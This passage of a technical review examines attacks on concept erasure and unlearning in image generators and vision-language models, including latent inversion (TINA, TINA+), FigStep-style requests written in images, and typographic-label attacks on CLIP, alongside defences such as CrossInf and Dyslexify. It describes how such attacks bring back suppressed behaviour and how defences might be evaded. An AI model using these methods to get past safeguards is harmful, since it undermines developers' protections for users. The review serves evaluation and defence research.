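Weng and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about IRECE. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can switch IRECE off, as they can any run-time defence. On a hosted service, they could look for latents in which the concept draws too little attention to reach the threshold. If the service accepted partly denoised latents, they could also begin after the step at which IRECE acts. SUA kept most of its effect against defences its designers had planned for, so it would be unwise to assume, without tests, that IRECE would withstand these attacks.

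An attacker might not need to know how the defence works if they can keep trying. IRECE draws new random noise each time, so an attack that fails once can later succeed with the same latent. If each attempt against ESD had an independent 35% chance of success, five attempts would have a nearly 90% chance of bringing the concept back at least once. The attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the concept is easier to suppress in some pictures than in others, but testing each picture only once still understates the risk. Checking the finished picture for the concept would be a useful second defence, because it would not depend on how the attacker made the latent.

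### Memory or copy?

Inverting a picture and then generating from the result is designed to return the original picture, and it might do so for almost anything. If an edited model returns the same beagle from a photograph, it may have retained the concept of a beagle, or it may only be copying the photograph. In Weng and colleagues' test, the detector found the concept in 96.1% of the reference pictures they inverted, so copying those pictures perfectly would have scored about 96%. The edited models scored between 92.9% and 94.9%.

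The difference matters little to a company that only wants its image editor to refuse nude photographs, but a great deal to a person who wants their face removed from the model's weights. An attacker who inverts a photograph of that person already has it, so recovering it from the model does not show that the model stored anything about the person.

In *TINA*, an early study, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inverted images with an empty prompt and refined the latent at each step, which corrected the errors of standard inversion. Models edited to erase a concept still redrew it, and the researchers called this "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge had survived.

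In *TINA+*, the same group (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found a serious problem with that conclusion when they tried the method on an untrained denoising network with random weights. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the target in the network's output, as a percentage of 50 pictures.

| Inversion method | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift's face |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion, empty prompt | 48 | 86 |
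| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA, starting from a partly noised picture | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

An untrained network has learned nothing about Taylor Swift, so all the successes in the first three rows were copies. TINA copied better than standard inversion because it was better at reconstructing pictures. Using the same method on an edited model could therefore make it look as if a concept had survived when it had not.

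TINA+ tries to exclude such copies by checking how the latent changes on its way to noise. In normal diffusion, a picture's latent $z_0$ gradually gives way to random noise. If $a_t$ is the share of the picture's signal left at step $t$ and $D$ the number of values in the latent, the expected size of the latent is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t \rVert_2^2 = a_t \lVert z_0 \rVert_2^2 + (1 - a_t)\, D$$

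With the random network, the latent's size fell far below that expected of ordinary noise, so the latent never turned into such noise and could keep the picture in another form. TINA+ penalises a latent whose size is more than ten standard deviations too small. It also skips the first tenth of the inversion, where the calculation is unstable, and instead adds the right amount of noise directly to the picture.

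Even with these limits, edited models redrew erased concepts very often. Xiang and colleagues tested eight edits meant to erase nudity, and TINA+ succeeded 91.7% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for the prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk. Against AdvUnlearn, the rates were 92.4% and 23.2%. TINA+ also succeeded in 97.5% of cases against STEREO, which had resisted concept inversion well in earlier tests. When they used STEREO to erase three celebrities, all five prompt attacks failed every time, while TINA+ brought the faces back in 94%, 46% and 64% of pictures. On PixArt, a generator with a different architecture, TINA+ recovered parachutes from 42 of 50 pictures.

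These results show that most current edits do little to block this route. They are weaker evidence that the edited models retain the erased concept, because the control is a random network, which is very easy to beat since it cannot draw anything. A test that stops a random network from copying Taylor Swift may still allow a trained network to copy unfamiliar things. A generator trained on many dogs but no beagles could probably redraw a beagle from a good latent by using what it had learned about fur, ears and other dogs. Xiang and colleagues also inverted pictures that the unedited Stable Diffusion had generated, which might be easier to reconstruct than real photographs.

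Another group compared erased concepts with ordinary ones. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, argued that an effective edit should make the latents for a concept's pictures very unlikely to come up by chance. They inverted pictures of the erased concept, $E$, and ordinary pictures from COCO, $R$, and calculated how likely each latent was under the random distribution $\mathcal{N}$ from which the model normally starts. They then compared the two distances from that distribution:

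$$d(E, R) = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E, \mathcal{N})}{\mathrm{EMD}(R, \mathcal{N})}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much one distribution of likelihoods must change to match another. An EMD ratio near 1 means that pictures of the erased concept are about as plausible as ordinary ones. Across nine methods and six concepts, the highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, far below the 43 that Rusanovsky and colleagues use to illustrate a good erasure. Many of the edited models had ratios close to the unedited model's.

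Each picture examined had at least ten clearly different latents, so a developer could not protect a picture by blocking just one of them.

The comparison shows that the edits barely changed how the model handles the concept's pictures. It doesn't show that the model learned the concept in training, nor do Rusanovsky and colleagues claim this. They count a picture as remembered if the model can generate it, even by generalising from other pictures. In one test, they cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result. The model roughly reproduced the shuffled picture, which it is very unlikely to have seen in training. But the copy was poor and its latent was less likely than the intact church's, so the measure does respond to how unusual a picture is.

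The best control would be a generator trained only on the retained data. Researchers would invert the same pictures with it and with the edited model, using the same number of steps and the same limits on the latent. If both redrew beagles equally well, success with the edited model would show only that generators can copy beagles without having been trained on them. If the edited model did much better, the difference would suggest that it retained something from its original training. Training such a control is expensive for Stable Diffusion, but the same design would work with small models, such as those Pham and colleagues trained on handwritten digits.

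Lu and colleagues instead test models without giving them a picture of the concept, so if the concept appears, it cannot have been copied from the input. They add extra random noise during generation, which can push the process into regions where traces of the concept remain. When Liu and colleagues ran this noise probe on ten unlearned models with a set of nudity prompts, nudity appeared in 40.3% of cases, compared with 24.3% for the prompts alone. The effect is much smaller than that of inversion, but it is better evidence that the edited models could still generate the concept themselves.

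## Whether text written in an image brings an erased concept back

Writing a request in an image doesn't require the model's gradients or scores, as an optimised perturbation does, or an interface that accepts latents, as an inverted latent does. If a model has stopped answering typed questions about beagles, a user can upload an image containing the same question. An edit that suppressed the answer only for typed words may then fail.

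Most tests of whether text in an image brings back an erased concept use harmful requests, and they usually count an attack as successful if the unlearned model stops refusing. Only a few studies have tried to measure whether the model recovers a forgotten fact, which is a stricter standard.

### The standard test and its layout

Several unlearning studies take their written requests from the benchmark in *FigStep* (2023). Gong, Ran and colleagues built the benchmark to test whether a language model's safety training still works once the model can also process images. GPT-4 wrote 50 harmful questions on each of ten topics, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each image shows black text on a white background, worded as the title of an unfinished numbered list. The model also receives a harmless typed instruction to fill in the list.

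On average, six open models gave a prohibited answer to 44.8% of the questions when they were typed and 82.5% when they were written in a picture. Gong and colleagues tried each picture five times and counted a success if any attempt worked, so these rates are higher than single attempts would give.

The layout mattered as much as the use of a picture. In a smaller experiment with 50 questions, a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 complied with 92% of the FigStep pictures, 60% of the prompts with the same words all typed, and none of the prompts where the picture held the plain question and the typed text simply asked for an answer. For CogVLM, the three rates were 82%, 0% and 4%. A model that refuses requests in one layout may therefore comply with them in another.

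Gong and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal vectors. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the vectors for harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups when the requests were typed, but overlapped when they were in pictures. A refusal that depends on telling the groups apart would therefore often fail on pictures. This can't be the full explanation, because CogVLM's vectors didn't separate in either format.

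These models had only ordinary safety training. Unlearning might do better, because it also makes the harmful answer itself less probable.

### Unlearning in one form and testing in the other

Chakraborty and colleagues found that unlearning on text alone protected LLaVA against many harmful images. Balaji and colleagues later ran a similar test on three models, using FigStep's images, and also tested the opposite direction, from images to text.

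The three models have similar language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but connect images to them differently. LLaVA-1.5 places word-like image vectors beside the question. InstructBLIP does the same but first compresses the image into 32 vectors. IDEFICS passes image information through extra layers in the language model.

For unlearning on text, Balaji and colleagues used 1,500 harmful exchanges as the forget set and 617 ordinary questions as the retain set. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the language model, and then tested the model on the 500 FigStep pictures. For unlearning on images, they used 1,500 attacks that combine pictures and text, then tested the model with 72 typed requests on 12 harmful topics, each phrased six ways.

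The two judges described earlier scored the replies. The search for refusal phrases gives a non-refusal rate, and the safety classifier, LlamaGuard 4, gives the share of replies judged unsafe. That share is probably too low, since human annotators found that LlamaGuard 4 missed many harmful replies from unlearned models.

### Two tests of the same edit

On FigStep, unlearning on text seemed to work almost perfectly. Balaji and colleagues then tested the same three edited models on a new set of pictures in eleven styles. Some pictures contained a plain question. In others, the request was presented as course material or fiction, written in another language, or had its letters encoded. The table gives the non-refusal rate, then the share judged unsafe, both in percent.

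| Model | FigStep, before unlearning | FigStep, after unlearning | Varied pictures, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.6 / 33.8 | 0.9 / 0.4 | 69.2 / 16.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 96.6 / 12.4 | 4.4 / 0.0 | 57.7 / 19.2 |
| IDEFICS | 92.6 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 64.4 / 39.4 |

The number of varied pictures is uncertain. Balaji and colleagues say there were 90, and their appendix gives no count. But all but one of the percentages they report for this test correspond to whole numbers of replies out of 104, and most don't correspond to whole numbers out of 90. If there were 104 pictures, LlamaGuard judged 17 of LLaVA's replies unsafe, 20 of InstructBLIP's and 41 of IDEFICS's.

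The models' weights were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the pictures and the text typed with them. A developer who had used only FigStep would have concluded that unlearning on text stops written requests. That conclusion could be misleading, because LlamaGuard judged only 0.3% of IDEFICS's FigStep replies unsafe before unlearning, so by that measure there was almost nothing to detect. After unlearning, the same model still gave unsafe replies to varied pictures 39.4% of the time.

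The near-zero FigStep rates may also partly reflect the models refusing anything in that layout. Balaji and colleagues used only typed questions from TruthfulQA to check the models' remaining abilities after unlearning on text. They did not report whether the models would still complete a harmless written list, such as the features of a beagle. If the models refused that too, the FigStep result would show a general loss of ability rather than selective forgetting.

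Balaji and colleagues write that attackers using the varied pictures recover up to 58–69% of the suppressed harmful behaviours, but those figures are non-refusal rates, so they may include nonsense from a model that could not decode the scrambled letters. The researchers did not test the varied pictures on the models before unlearning, so it is unclear how much of the original behaviour came back. They also report only totals. Results for each style would help to show which layouts defeat the edit and which only confuse the model.

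The unsafe replies are enough to show that unlearning on text did not reliably stop written requests.

### Is text harder to protect than images?

Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning transfers better from text to images than from images to text. After unlearning on images, all three models refused nearly every image attack of the kind used in training. But when the researchers typed requests on the same topics, LLaVA failed to refuse 40.3%, IDEFICS 31.9% and InstructBLIP only 3.1%. LlamaGuard judged 13.9%, 9.7% and 2.8% of the replies unsafe, respectively.

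They attribute the differences to how the models join image and text. InstructBLIP's 32 vectors tie the two closely together, so an edit learned on one reaches the other. IDEFICS also ties image and text together, but across many layers, and plain unlearning makes poor use of this connection. In LLaVA, the image and text vectors sit side by side, and the language model can learn to treat them differently.

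The comparison between directions is unfair, though, because the test from text to images used 500 pictures in one layout, while the test from images to text used six phrasings. When the pictures varied too, the result reversed. In all three models, both judges recorded higher rates for requests written in images after unlearning on text than for typed requests after unlearning on images. The two sets of requests also differ in topic and difficulty, so this doesn't prove that images are harder to protect, but it does suggest that much of the reported asymmetry came from the choice of test.

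The architectural explanation also relies on unstable results. Balaji and colleagues later repeated the unlearning on images with the same data, again editing only the language model. LLaVA's and InstructBLIP's non-refusal rates for typed requests hardly changed, at 44.4% and 2.8%. IDEFICS's rate fell from 31.9% to 4.2%, and its accuracy on ordinary image questions rose from 11.5% to 28.5%. They do not explain the difference. With one run per condition, a gap between IDEFICS and InstructBLIP could come from chance in training as easily as from their designs.

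### Choosing which blocks to edit

CrossInf, the method that Balaji and colleagues propose, tries to improve transfer without collecting a second forget set. It looks for the parts of the language model that affect both kinds of input and limits unlearning to them:

1. Take the forget set in one form, such as text, and a small probe set of harmful examples in the other form, here pictures. The researchers used 100 forget examples and 50 probe examples for this step.
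2. Divide the model into blocks. A block is one adapted component in one layer, such as the part of layer 15 that computes attention queries.
3. For each example and block, compute the gradients of the two adapter matrices and keep only their sizes. This reduces each example to two numbers per block.
4. Use these numbers to estimate how strongly unlearning each forget example would affect each probe example through that block.
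5. Add up the estimates for each block, ignoring their signs, and rank the blocks.
6. Run the usual unlearning on the top *k* percent of blocks and freeze the rest.

The probe examples help only to choose the blocks, and the model never trains on them. With $G_f$ and $G_{\text{cross}}$ for the tables of gradient sizes from the forget and probe examples, $n_f$ for the number of forget examples and $\lambda$ for a small stabilising constant, the score of block $b$ is

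$$S_b = \sum_{i,j}\left|\left(G_{\text{cross}}\, C^{-1} G_f^{\top}\right)_{ij}\right|, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n_f}G_f^{\top}G_f + \lambda I$$

The matrix $C$ corrects for how large the gradients in a block usually are. It is only 2×2, so inverting it is trivial, and scoring the whole model took between 75 and 108 seconds. However, this shortcut ignores gradient direction. A block can score highly because it responds strongly to both pictures and text, even if an update that suppresses harmful answers to one would do nothing for the other.

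By LlamaGuard's count, CrossInf nearly eliminated unsafe replies to the varied pictures. The rate was 0% for every model and setting except LLaVA at *k* = 10, where it was 1.9%. The non-refusal rates look very different:

| Model | Plain unlearning (all blocks) | *k* = 10 | *k* = 30 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.2% | 76.0% | 47.1% | 62.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 57.7% | 13.5% | 63.5% | 42.9% |
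| IDEFICS | 64.4% | 98.1% | 22.1% | 3.8% |

Balaji and colleagues highlight the best setting for each model, which gives 47.1%, 13.5% and 3.8%. But they chose those settings using results on these same pictures. Elsewhere they say they used *k* = 50 for LLaVA and *k* = 30 for the other two throughout, and those settings give 62.5%, 63.5% and 22.1%. Only IDEFICS clearly improved. LLaVA's gain and InstructBLIP's loss were each six or seven replies out of 104, which could be chance.

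A developer would also have trouble choosing *k* in advance, because the best value differs for each model. For IDEFICS, the non-refusal rate ranges from 3.8% to 98.1% depending on *k*. At the highest rate, the model failed to refuse 102 of 104 requests, yet LlamaGuard found nothing unsafe in any reply. Many of those replies may have been meaningless. Published examples from LLaVA, edited with CrossInf on images, show it repeating a typed question seven times or repeatedly saying that it does not understand. Such replies don't help an attacker, but they also don't show that the model has learned to recognise the request.

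Results for typed requests after unlearning on images follow the same pattern. CrossInf cut the share of LLaVA replies judged unsafe from 13.9% to 1.4%, while the non-refusal rate rose from 40.3% to 43.1%. For IDEFICS, the rates with CrossInf were 0% and 27.8%. In the repeated run, plain unlearning had reached 1.4% and 4.2%, so the benefit of choosing blocks is hard to separate from the variation between runs.

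CrossInf offers little evidence that robustness must come from training on difficult inputs, because it changes where the model learns rather than its training data. A more direct test would unlearn on written requests in many styles and then try styles left out of the training. Training on a single style is probably too narrow. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, unlearning on FigStep pictures alone left LLaVA-1.5 much more vulnerable to other image attacks than unlearning on text did.

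### Editing one part at a time

Balaji and colleagues ran unlearning on images four more times per model, each time training a different part, to find out which part has to change. The table gives non-refusal rates in percent, first for image attacks like those in training and then for typed requests.

| Part edited | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 / 73.6 | 90.1 / 95.2 | 76.5 / 100 |
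| Vision encoder | 59.9 / 73.6 | 26.9 / 96.1 | 50.8 / 100 |
| Connector | 41.3 / 73.6 | 83.3 / 100 | 3.5 / 100 |
| Language model | 0.3 / 44.4 | 0.4 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 4.2 |
| Connector and language model | 0.1 / 26.4 | 88.5 / 91.7 | 0.0 / 36.1 |

Of the single parts, only the language model produced any transfer to typed requests. Balaji and colleagues infer that safety unlearning does not need to target the vision encoder or the connector. This fits Chakraborty and colleagues' argument that the language model is the only part every input must pass through.

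A typed request with no picture gives LLaVA's vision encoder and connector nothing to process, so editing them could not have changed the reply, as the unchanged 73.6% confirms. The failure of these two edits is therefore less informative than it looks. For requests written in images, the useful experiment would be the reverse, editing each part on text or pictures and then testing it with varied writing in images. Balaji and colleagues did not do this, so editing the vision encoder might still help against written requests.

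Editing the connector of IDEFICS gives the simplest example of the sceptics' case. The edit cut non-refusals of image attacks from 76.5% to 3.5%, which would look like a success if the model were tested only on the kind of input used in training. The same model still failed to refuse every typed request, because the edit had blocked one route to the behaviour and left the rest of the model unchanged.

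Training the connector along with the language model helped LLaVA, seemed to hurt IDEFICS and failed completely with InstructBLIP, which hardly refused even the image attacks. Balaji and colleagues write that InstructBLIP's results were identical with and without the connector, but their figures for typed requests are 91.7% with it and 2.8% without. A failed training run could explain the higher figure. Either way, the experiment doesn't show whether training both parts is useful.

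### What changed inside the models

Balaji and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations before and after unlearning, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). They ran 100 examples each of harmful text, harmful images, safe text and safe images through both versions of a model. With $X$ for a layer's activations before unlearning and $Y$ for those after, one row per example, the measure is

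$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

A value of 1 means unlearning has kept the examples in the same arrangement relative to one another, and lower values mean it has rearranged them. In all three models, the value stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and fell in the last ones, most sharply for harmful inputs of the kind used in training. The adapters' largest changes were also in the last layers, whether the training used text or images.

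In five of the six combinations of model and direction, better transfer went with a larger change in how the model represented the kind of input not used for unlearning. The exception was LLaVA unlearned on text. Its non-refusal rate on FigStep fell from 86% to 1%, but the value for harmful images remained at 0.95. Balaji and colleagues conclude that the edit moved a boundary near the output, between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and barely changed how the model represented the images.

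That reading is consistent with the sceptics' expectation that an edit changes what a model does with a concept without removing the concept. But the measure summarises whole layers, so a small change in the direction that determines whether the model answers or refuses could greatly affect the output while barely lowering the value. A high value is therefore compatible with a boundary shift but can't show by itself that the harmful knowledge is intact. A low value doesn't show that the knowledge is gone either, since general damage to a model would also rearrange its activations.

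The varied pictures are a better test of whether deep changes protect a model, and in these three models a larger internal change did not bring clearly better protection. InstructBLIP's activations changed most and from the earliest layer, around layer 20, so it should have resisted the pictures best if erasure gives general protection by changing a model's representations. It had the lowest non-refusal rate of the three, at 57.7%, but LlamaGuard judged 19.2% of its replies unsafe, slightly more than LLaVA's 16.3%.

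### Recovering facts instead of compliance

Private facts are a cleaner test of whether erased knowledge has come back than harmful answers are, because an answer about a private fact is either right or wrong. A model that gives a harmful answer may be drawing on knowledge that the edit never targeted, or may have failed to refuse. Chen and colleagues' version of FigStep uses private facts and counts only the forgotten fact as a success.

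The results show little recovery. Across ten unlearning methods, written requests drew out the forgotten answer between 0% and 21% of the time. The model with no unlearning, which had learned all the facts, gave it 14% of the time, and the retain-only model, which had never seen the facts, gave it 7% of the time. The 0% rate came from gradient ascent, which had also destroyed most of the model's other abilities. Four methods had higher rates than the model with no unlearning, but this is more likely to be noise than a real effect.

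The experiment had little chance of showing more recovery because there was almost no knowledge to suppress in the first place. On ordinary fill-in-the-blank questions about the forgotten people, the model trained on all the data was right 13.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the retain-only model.

In a newer study, *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) taught Gemma4-E4B invented private information, which it clearly learned, and then applied five unlearning methods to 5% of that information. IDK and SMFA train the model to refuse. UNDIAL, ASU and FPD (the researchers' own method) train it towards an altered version of its original answers, in which the private facts are less probable. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the private fact.

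| Method | Ordinary typed questions | Questions written in an image | Adversarial text prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.0 | 29.4 | 79.4 |
| SMFA | 50.3 | 17.2 | 57.5 |
| UNDIAL | 40.0 | 18.3 | 37.3 |
| ASU | 30.3 | 12.8 | 27.9 |
| IDK | 1.3 | 8.0 | 12.4 |
| FPD | 7.3 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

Questions written in an image look like a weak attack here because the format itself made the model miss most of the answers. Even before unlearning, it gave the right fact for only 29.4% of them (first row). With SMFA, UNDIAL and ASU, an attacker would do better to type the question normally, because those methods left much of the information easy to retrieve.

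With IDK, the model answered 1.3% of typed questions correctly, compared with 79.0% originally, which suggested that the facts had almost disappeared. When the questions were in pictures, it answered 8.0% correctly, compared with 29.4% originally, so it kept more than a quarter of its original rate. With FPD, it kept about a tenth of the original rate on typed questions and nearly a third on questions in pictures. These comparisons are approximate, since the two tests may not have used exactly the same questions.

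Guessing is unlikely to explain the correct answers to questions written in images, because Gemma4-E4B got none of the typed questions right before it learned the invented facts. A retain-only model might do slightly better, because it would have learned what typical answers look like, but Gu and colleagues did not train one. Their figures suggest that refusals learned from typed questions carry over only partly when the same questions appear in a picture. IDK also lowered the model's average score on two general tests of image understanding from 46.5 to 35.1, and FPD lowered it to 39.8.

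## Whether an image encoder can be stopped from reading text

A question written in an image can reach a language model only if the vision encoder encodes the text. Some researchers have therefore tried to stop CLIP from reading text. They treat written text as the concept to erase, while everything else in the picture should still affect the encoding as before. They mainly want to prevent errors caused by misleading labels. If somebody writes "beagle" on a teapot, an encoder that cannot read should still encode the picture as a teapot.

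An encoder that has been stopped from reading text might also make ordinary concept erasure more robust. A developer who has broken the match between photographs of beagles and the word "beagle" may not have broken the match between the word written in an image and the same word typed as text. A label in a photograph could then still lead the model to match the photograph to "beagle".

### Labels that override the object

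Goh and colleagues found in 2021 that CLIP can identify an object by the label on it instead of by the object itself, and the weakness is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of label attacks on household robots, reports that 99 vision-language models lost an average of 26% of their accuracy on *SCAM* (2025), a benchmark of photographs with real labels.

In one well-known example, a sheet of paper with "iPad" written on it shifted CLIP's prediction for an apple towards the device. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau started from this example in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) and asked whether CLIP's image vectors keep written words separate from the things they name. They learned a linear transformation of CLIP's output to separate the two. This reduced errors caused by written labels, but in a later comparison it lowered average accuracy on ten ordinary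 datasets from 61.6% to 49.5%.

That comparison comes from Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, who left both encoders alone. They learned a single word vector and placed it before the class name in each candidate label, so that CLIP compares the picture with "a photo of a", the learned vector and "teapot". If $x$ is a photograph, $\bar{x}$ the same photograph with a wrong label added, $y$ the true class, $p$ CLIP's usual probabilities and $p'$ its probabilities with the prefix, the training loss is

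$$L = -\log p'(y \mid \bar{x}) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p'(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards the right answer on the labelled photograph. The second measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and keeps the answers on clean photographs as they were. With the prefix, average accuracy on three sets of photographs with real labels rose from 46.8% to 64.5%, while accuracy on the ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 60.9%. Without the second term, accuracy on the ordinary datasets fell to 55.4%.

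Defense-Prefix doesn't require recomputing image vectors, which is convenient for anyone who has stored a large number of them. But the image encoder still reads text, so the teapot's vector still contains "beagle", and the prefix only makes the candidate labels less sensitive to it. Like any change on the text side, Defense-Prefix can't protect LLaVA, which uses only CLIP's image encoder.

### Suppressing features that respond to text

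Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool SAUCE uses, to the last layer of a small CLIP image encoder. To find features for text, they wrote wrong labels on photographs from ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) and kept every feature whose average activation rose by more than a set threshold. They then added any feature whose direction was close to that of one already chosen. This gave 495 of the autoencoder's 49,152 features, which the defence sets to zero while the model runs. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

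They compared this with Defense-Prefix on three sets of labelled photographs: Azuma and Matsui's RTA-100 (1,000 pictures), a set published with the earlier fine-tuning defence PAINT (110), and the Materzyńska set (fewer than 200). The table gives the percentage of objects that CLIP named correctly.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Feature suppression | 72 | 67 | 79 |
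| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Defense-Prefix and the method of Joseph and colleagues are best described as equal on the first two sets, with Defense-Prefix somewhat ahead on the third. Joseph and colleagues say their method wins on PAINT, but one percentage point on that set is about one photograph. The two defences combine easily because Defense-Prefix changes the text side and the other method changes the image side. Combining them helped only on the Materzyńska set, so they probably correct many of the same pictures on the other two.

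Absolute scores again vary between papers. On RTA-100, Joseph and colleagues' undefended model scored 66%, whereas Azuma and Matsui's scored 47% without the prefix and only 58% with it.

### Dyslexify

Suppressing features in the last layer removes information about the text after the encoder has added it to the image's vector. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the parts of the encoder that add this information.

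CLIP's usual vision encoder is a transformer. It cuts a picture into square patches and gives each one a vector, called a patch token. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information from the patches layer by layer through attention heads. Each head weights every patch and copies the weighted mixture of their contents to the class token, which finally becomes the image's vector.

Hufe and colleagues built their defence in four steps:

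1. They trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, on the class token at every layer. One probe predicted the object in the picture and the other predicted the word written on it. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was scarce at first and rose sharply in the second half of the layers, until the probe was right more than 99% of the time.
2. They added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to it.
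3. They went through the heads from the highest score down. A head joined the list if switching it off improved accuracy on labelled photographs. The search stopped when accuracy on clean ones had dropped by one percentage point, or after ten useless heads in a row.
4. They set the listed heads' contributions to the class token to zero and left the patch tokens unchanged.

The score in the second step, for head $i$ in layer $\ell$, is

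$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

where $A_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is the attention that the class token pays to patch $t$ of picture $x$ through that head. Only a few heads scored far above the average, and all of them were in the second half of the model. The final lists contained between 8 and 29 heads, at most about a tenth of the total.

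Hufe and colleagues ran a further experiment that supports a causal reading. They left the selected heads on but varied how much the class token attended to itself through them. The labels' effect weakened as the token attended more to itself and less to the patches.

The tests covered five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet-100, first on clean photographs and then on photographs with a wrong text label in the image. The last column shows how often the model, given a picture of a word, picked the right word from a short list before and after the edit.

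| Model, smallest first | Clean, no defence | Labelled, no defence | Labelled, Dyslexify | Labelled, text blurred | Word recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 79.8 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 83.7 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 83.2 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

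Dyslexify restored about 72% of the accuracy lost to labels in four of the models and 60% in ViT-G. On photographs with real handwritten labels, it raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Accuracy on clean photographs of everyday objects, food and aircraft mostly stayed within one point of the original, and the largest loss was 1.7 points.

The method also worked on a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. Misleading text lowered the model's accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

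Hufe and colleagues tested a much simpler defence, which ran a text detector over each labelled photograph and blurred any text it found. This beat Dyslexify on all five models and barely affected clean accuracy. Blurring has to run on every picture, whereas Dyslexify needs only one search per model. A developer who can run this extra step has little reason to edit the encoder, unless the detector misses text that the encoder can read.

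### The reading that remains

The word-recognition scores show that Dyslexify damages a useful skill and still doesn't fully stop the encoder from reading. An encoder that has lost up to 30 points would be a poor choice for searching scanned documents or recognising products by their packaging. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend Dyslexify only where misleading text is the greater danger. The edited models still picked the right word for between a quarter and just over half of the pictures, so some information about the writing must reach the class token by other routes.

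An attacker who knows which heads are off could look for writing that uses those routes. Hufe and colleagues describe such a test as infeasible, because an optimiser cannot compute gradients through the choice of a word as it can through pixel values. But an attacker could search without gradients, by trying many words, fonts, sizes and positions and keeping whatever works. This needs only the model's outputs. Dyslexify's computer-generated tests used three common fonts, which leaves many others to try. Someone with white-box access could also combine a label with an optimised perturbation, and Croce and colleagues' tests showed how easily perturbations mislead an ordinary CLIP encoder.

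A more basic limit is that Dyslexify stops some heads from copying text to the class token but leaves the text in the patch tokens. *Textural or Textual*, a layer-by-layer study of how such models process written words, finds that letter shapes and meanings already compete in the early layers, well before Dyslexify's probes could read the word from the class token. LLaVA takes its visual information from the patches, and Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit Dyslexify's value for vision-language models.

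### A faster search for the reading heads

In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues find the reading heads without labelled images and extend the edit to patch tokens. They point out that a head may attend to text without passing on anything about it, so they measure both how much a head attends to text and what it does with that text.

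They use 1,280 ImageNet photographs with words added at the edges, and examine only the last fifth of the encoder's layers. For each head they draw a large number of random directions $u$ in the space of its outputs, in the expectation that some will happen to line up with written text. For every direction and patch $j$, they calculate how much the head's output along $u$ would grow if it paid the patch more attention:

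$$\frac{\partial F(u)}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,\big(V_j(u) - F(u)\big)$$

Here $s_j$ is the head's raw attention score for the patch, $A_j$ is the resulting share of attention, $V_j(u)$ is the strength of the patch's content along $u$, and $F(u)$ is the attention-weighted average of those strengths. The value is positive when the patch contributes more than the average. $M_{\text{text}}$ is the mean of the positive values over patches with writing, and $M_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean over the other patches. The head's score is $M_{\text{text}}/(M_{\text{text}}+M_{\text{rest}})$, averaged over pictures and directions. A head counts as a reading head if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean for its layer. In those heads, Liu and colleagues make the class token attend only to itself.

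The search takes less than a minute per model. Dyslexify's search took between one and seven hours on the full ImageNet-100 training set, although Hufe and colleagues say that searching a smaller sample finds nearly the same heads.

The next table shows accuracy averaged over five OpenCLIP models. It lists Dyslexify twice, once with its published scores and once with the scores of a version that Liu and colleagues rebuilt from their own small sample.

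| Defence | RTA-100 | Materzyńska set | PAINT | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify, rebuilt | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 81.3 |
| Dyslexify, published | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 81.0 |
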